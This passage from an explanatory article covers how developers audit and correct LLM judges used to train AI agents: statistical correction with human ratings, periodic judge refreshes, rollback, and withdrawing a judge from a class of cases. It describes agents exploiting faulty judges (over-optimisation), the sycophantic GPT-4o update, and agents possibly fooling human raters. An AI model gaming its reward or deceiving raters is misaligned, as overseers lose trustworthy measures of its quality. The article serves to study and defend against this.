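An error is +1 when the judge wrongly passes a response, −1 when it wrongly fails one and 0 otherwise. The average squared error is 0.16 and the average error is 0.08, so the variance is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.1536. The variance of the verdicts is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476. The margin is

1.96 × √(0.1536 / 400 + 0.1476 / 100,000) = 0.038

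The corrected rate is therefore 74%, plus or minus 3.8 points. The 400 human ratings alone would also have given 74%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 400), or 4.3 points, so adding the judge's 100,000 verdicts narrowed the margin by only half a point. The developer could have reached 3.8 points without the judge by collecting about 100 more human ratings. A judge that wrongly passed 3% and wrongly failed 1% would have narrowed the margin to 2.0 points, which would take about 1,600 human ratings to match.

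Using the judge's verdicts without correcting them is much worse than not using the judge at all. The verdicts alone give an estimate of 82% with a margin of error of 0.2 points, but that estimate is wrong by 8 points. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found the same problem in comparisons of translation systems. Intervals based only on one prompted language model's scores should have contained the true difference 95% of the time, but did so only about 30%.

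A bad enough judge can make the corrected estimate less precise than human ratings alone. If people had failed what the judge passed in 15% of cases and passed what it failed in 7%, the correction would still be 8 points, but the margin would be 4.5 points. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight estimated from the data, which can fall to zero so that the judge is ignored. In the original example the best weight is about 0.63, which reduces the margin to 3.6 points. With the best weight, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, a rule that Gao and colleagues derive for comparisons between two systems. Here the correlation is 0.55, so the saving is about 31%.

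This kind of correction is also limited for the strongest agents. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can save more than half of the human labels. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still.

The method relies on three assumptions, and training tends to break all of them:

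- The audited cases come from the same source as the rest. An audit from before the last 500 training steps describes an agent that no longer exists.
- The judge has not learned from the audited cases. Once a developer uses those ratings to retrain it, the next audit needs new ones.
- The human ratings are correct. If the agent has fooled the raters, the corrected rate includes their mistake.

A developer who repeats the audit should also track wrong passes and wrong fails separately. If wrong passes rose from 12% to 18% of cases and wrong fails from 4% to 10%, the correction would stay at 8 points, but the judge would disagree with people on 28% of cases instead of 16%. With 400 cases in each audit, the disagreement rate has to change by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

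Rare kinds of response need their own samples, because a kind that makes up 1% of the output will appear only about four times among 400 cases. The developer can draw extra cases of that kind at random, then give each one less weight in the overall average. To compare two versions of an agent, it's best to give both the same requests. In Gao and colleagues' six sets of translation data, using different inputs for the two systems increased the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average.

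### Stop, refresh, continue

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested a way to repair the judge during training. The agent trains against the judge until real quality falls. The developer then pauses training, collects fresh expert feedback on the agent's current output, updates the judge and resumes.

In these experiments, a stronger language model stood in for the human expert, and its scores also served as the measure of real quality. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned first experiments for AI alignment research proposals, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The judge in each setting was based on the same model as the agent, so it was much weaker than the expert.

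To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each agent directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 scored samples and raised the agent's average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. The percentages below are shares of those gains.

| How the judge learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
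| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| From a grading guide in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| From fine-tuning on fewer samples | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| From fine-tuning on more samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with a smaller saving |

For the second row, the expert model wrote a grading guide based on ten graded examples. After every 50 training steps, about 100 new expert ratings showed whether quality had fallen. If it had fallen by more than one standard deviation, the expert model wrote a new guide. The first guides helped the story writer, but later ones did little, and for research plans the guides worked no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Most of the expert samples were used to check for decline and to choose between candidate guides.

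Fine-tuned judges stayed reliable for longer, so Ye and Benton refreshed them every few hundred steps without waiting for quality to fall. The version for stories that needed the fewest expert samples used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more in each round. Much smaller amounts made the judge agree with the expert less than before. A human expert who took ten minutes to read and criticise each story would need 250 hours for a round of 1,500.

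A further experiment gives good evidence that the fresh feedback mattered. The team took the judges from successive rounds and used each to train a new agent from scratch. Those from the second and third rounds produced the full gain, while the first, which had seen only the untrained agent's stories, did not. On the untrained agent's stories, all of them agreed with the expert about equally well. The difference appeared only after several hundred steps, so a test on ordinary stories would have missed it. (The later judges had also learned from more samples in total, which may explain part of their advantage.)

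Written feedback helped far more than bare scores. A judge trained only on the expert's scores, with as many samples as the largest story run, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert, which then collapsed again. Judges that learned from the written criticism without the scores did as well as judges that had both. This is discouraging for developers who collect only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. But the score-only judge also gave its score immediately, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, and that may account for some of the gap. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, however, judges that answered immediately mostly trained better story writers, which is evidence against this explanation.

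Ye and Benton found that carefully selecting cases for the expert did not improve the judge's agreement with the expert over random selection. They tried picking the stories on which the judge's repeated grades varied most, and those on which judge and expert disagreed most. Two guides written from the same stories differed from each other more than the selection methods did. Christiano and colleagues, and Gleave and Irving, had also found uncertainty a disappointing guide to what to ask. But Ye and Benton tested only prompted judges, which can absorb five or ten examples, and measured agreement rather than the quality of a trained agent. Selection could matter more for a fine-tuned judge that learns from thousands of examples.

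The results come from two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The judge's scores sometimes stayed positively correlated with the expert's while real quality was falling, so a developer has to measure quality directly. Checks of 100 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings each would be too small, because the margin of error is about 9 points and only a drop of around 12 points between two checks would stand out.

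Even in a well-run loop, gains in Wolf and colleagues' experiments flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Averaging the judges from different rounds added little to using the newest one, at least with small judges. The starting point for each round of training mattered more. Restarting from the original agent was most reliable, whereas agents that continued from an over-optimised version often never recovered. Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation hard to reverse. A developer should therefore save versions of the agent often and return to one from before the decline, rather than rely on a better judge to repair the damage.

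### Other safeguards

Training an agent on several separate signals reduces the influence of any one faulty judge. This isn't always enough. OpenAI's GPT-4o update and the chatbots Meta trained on users' heart reactions both went wrong even though their training used several signals.

Limiting the weight of any one signal has better support, though it reduces the damage without removing the fault. In Meta's test, helpfulness fell much less with the lower weight on the heart judge, but the chatbot still picked up the habit of saying "bye".

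A judge's stated weight can also be misleading, because its influence depends on how much its scores vary as well. Suppose an accuracy judge has a weight of 0.9 and a thumbs judge has a weight of 0.1. If accuracy scores for replies to the same request typically vary by 0.1 and thumbs scores by 0.9, each judge adds a spread of 0.09 to the total, and the two influence the agent about equally. Limiting a judge's weight therefore does little to limit its influence unless the developer first puts the scores on a common scale.

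Human testers can notice problems that no test measures, but this helps only if someone acts on what they report. Before the GPT-4o update, experienced OpenAI staff spent time talking to each new model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". The tests that could block a release were the safety evaluations, which mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

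OpenAI has since promised to let testers' doubts block a launch. The case for doing so rests largely on that one episode, which the company described in hindsight, without figures for how often testers' doubts prove unfounded. But a false alarm usually only delays a launch, so giving testers this power seems sensible even on limited evidence.

Rollback has worked at least once, when OpenAI replaced an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within about a day of deciding to. But the flattery was obvious to millions of people, and a slow decline in accuracy might go unnoticed for months. Rollback also restores only the agent, so if the developer leaves the judge and its weight in training unchanged, the next training run will push the agent the same way.

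### When to take back a whole class of cases

Handing individual uncertain cases to people doesn't help when the judge is confidently wrong about an entire kind of case. The developer then has to withdraw the judge from that class, which means that its scores no longer count as rewards there. People rate as many of the cases as they can, starting with a random sample, and the agent doesn't train on the rest. Any of these observations would be a good reason to do this:

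- **The judge's errors cluster.** In the worked audit, suppose 40 of the 400 responses were about refunds, and 30 of the 48 wrong passes were among them. The judge would be wrong on at least three quarters of refund responses, even though its overall error rate is 16%.
- **Scores and approval move apart.** The judge's average score for the class rises from one audit to the next while people's approval falls.
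- **The class grows faster than its ratings.** If a kind of response goes from 0.1% of the output to 5%, the agent has probably found that it pays, and the judge may be relying on a handful of old ratings.
- **Refreshing the judge doesn't last.** Its agreement with people recovers after each update and collapses within a few hundred steps, as it did for the judge that learned only from scores.
- **People reverse their old verdicts** on the class more often than they normally contradict themselves.
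- **Better-informed people overrule the raters.** Specialists find errors in answers that raters approved, or users regret advice they liked. These cases should go to the people who can see the problem, because the original raters would only repeat the mistake.
- **Testers keep describing the same fault** and no existing measurement covers it.

Before the judge resumes assessing that class of cases, it should pass a new audit on the current agent's responses, using cases it wasn't trained on. If the developer wants to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 15%, the judge can get at most eight of 100 random cases wrong. It should pass another audit after a few hundred steps of training, because the differences between Ye and Benton's judges first appeared then.
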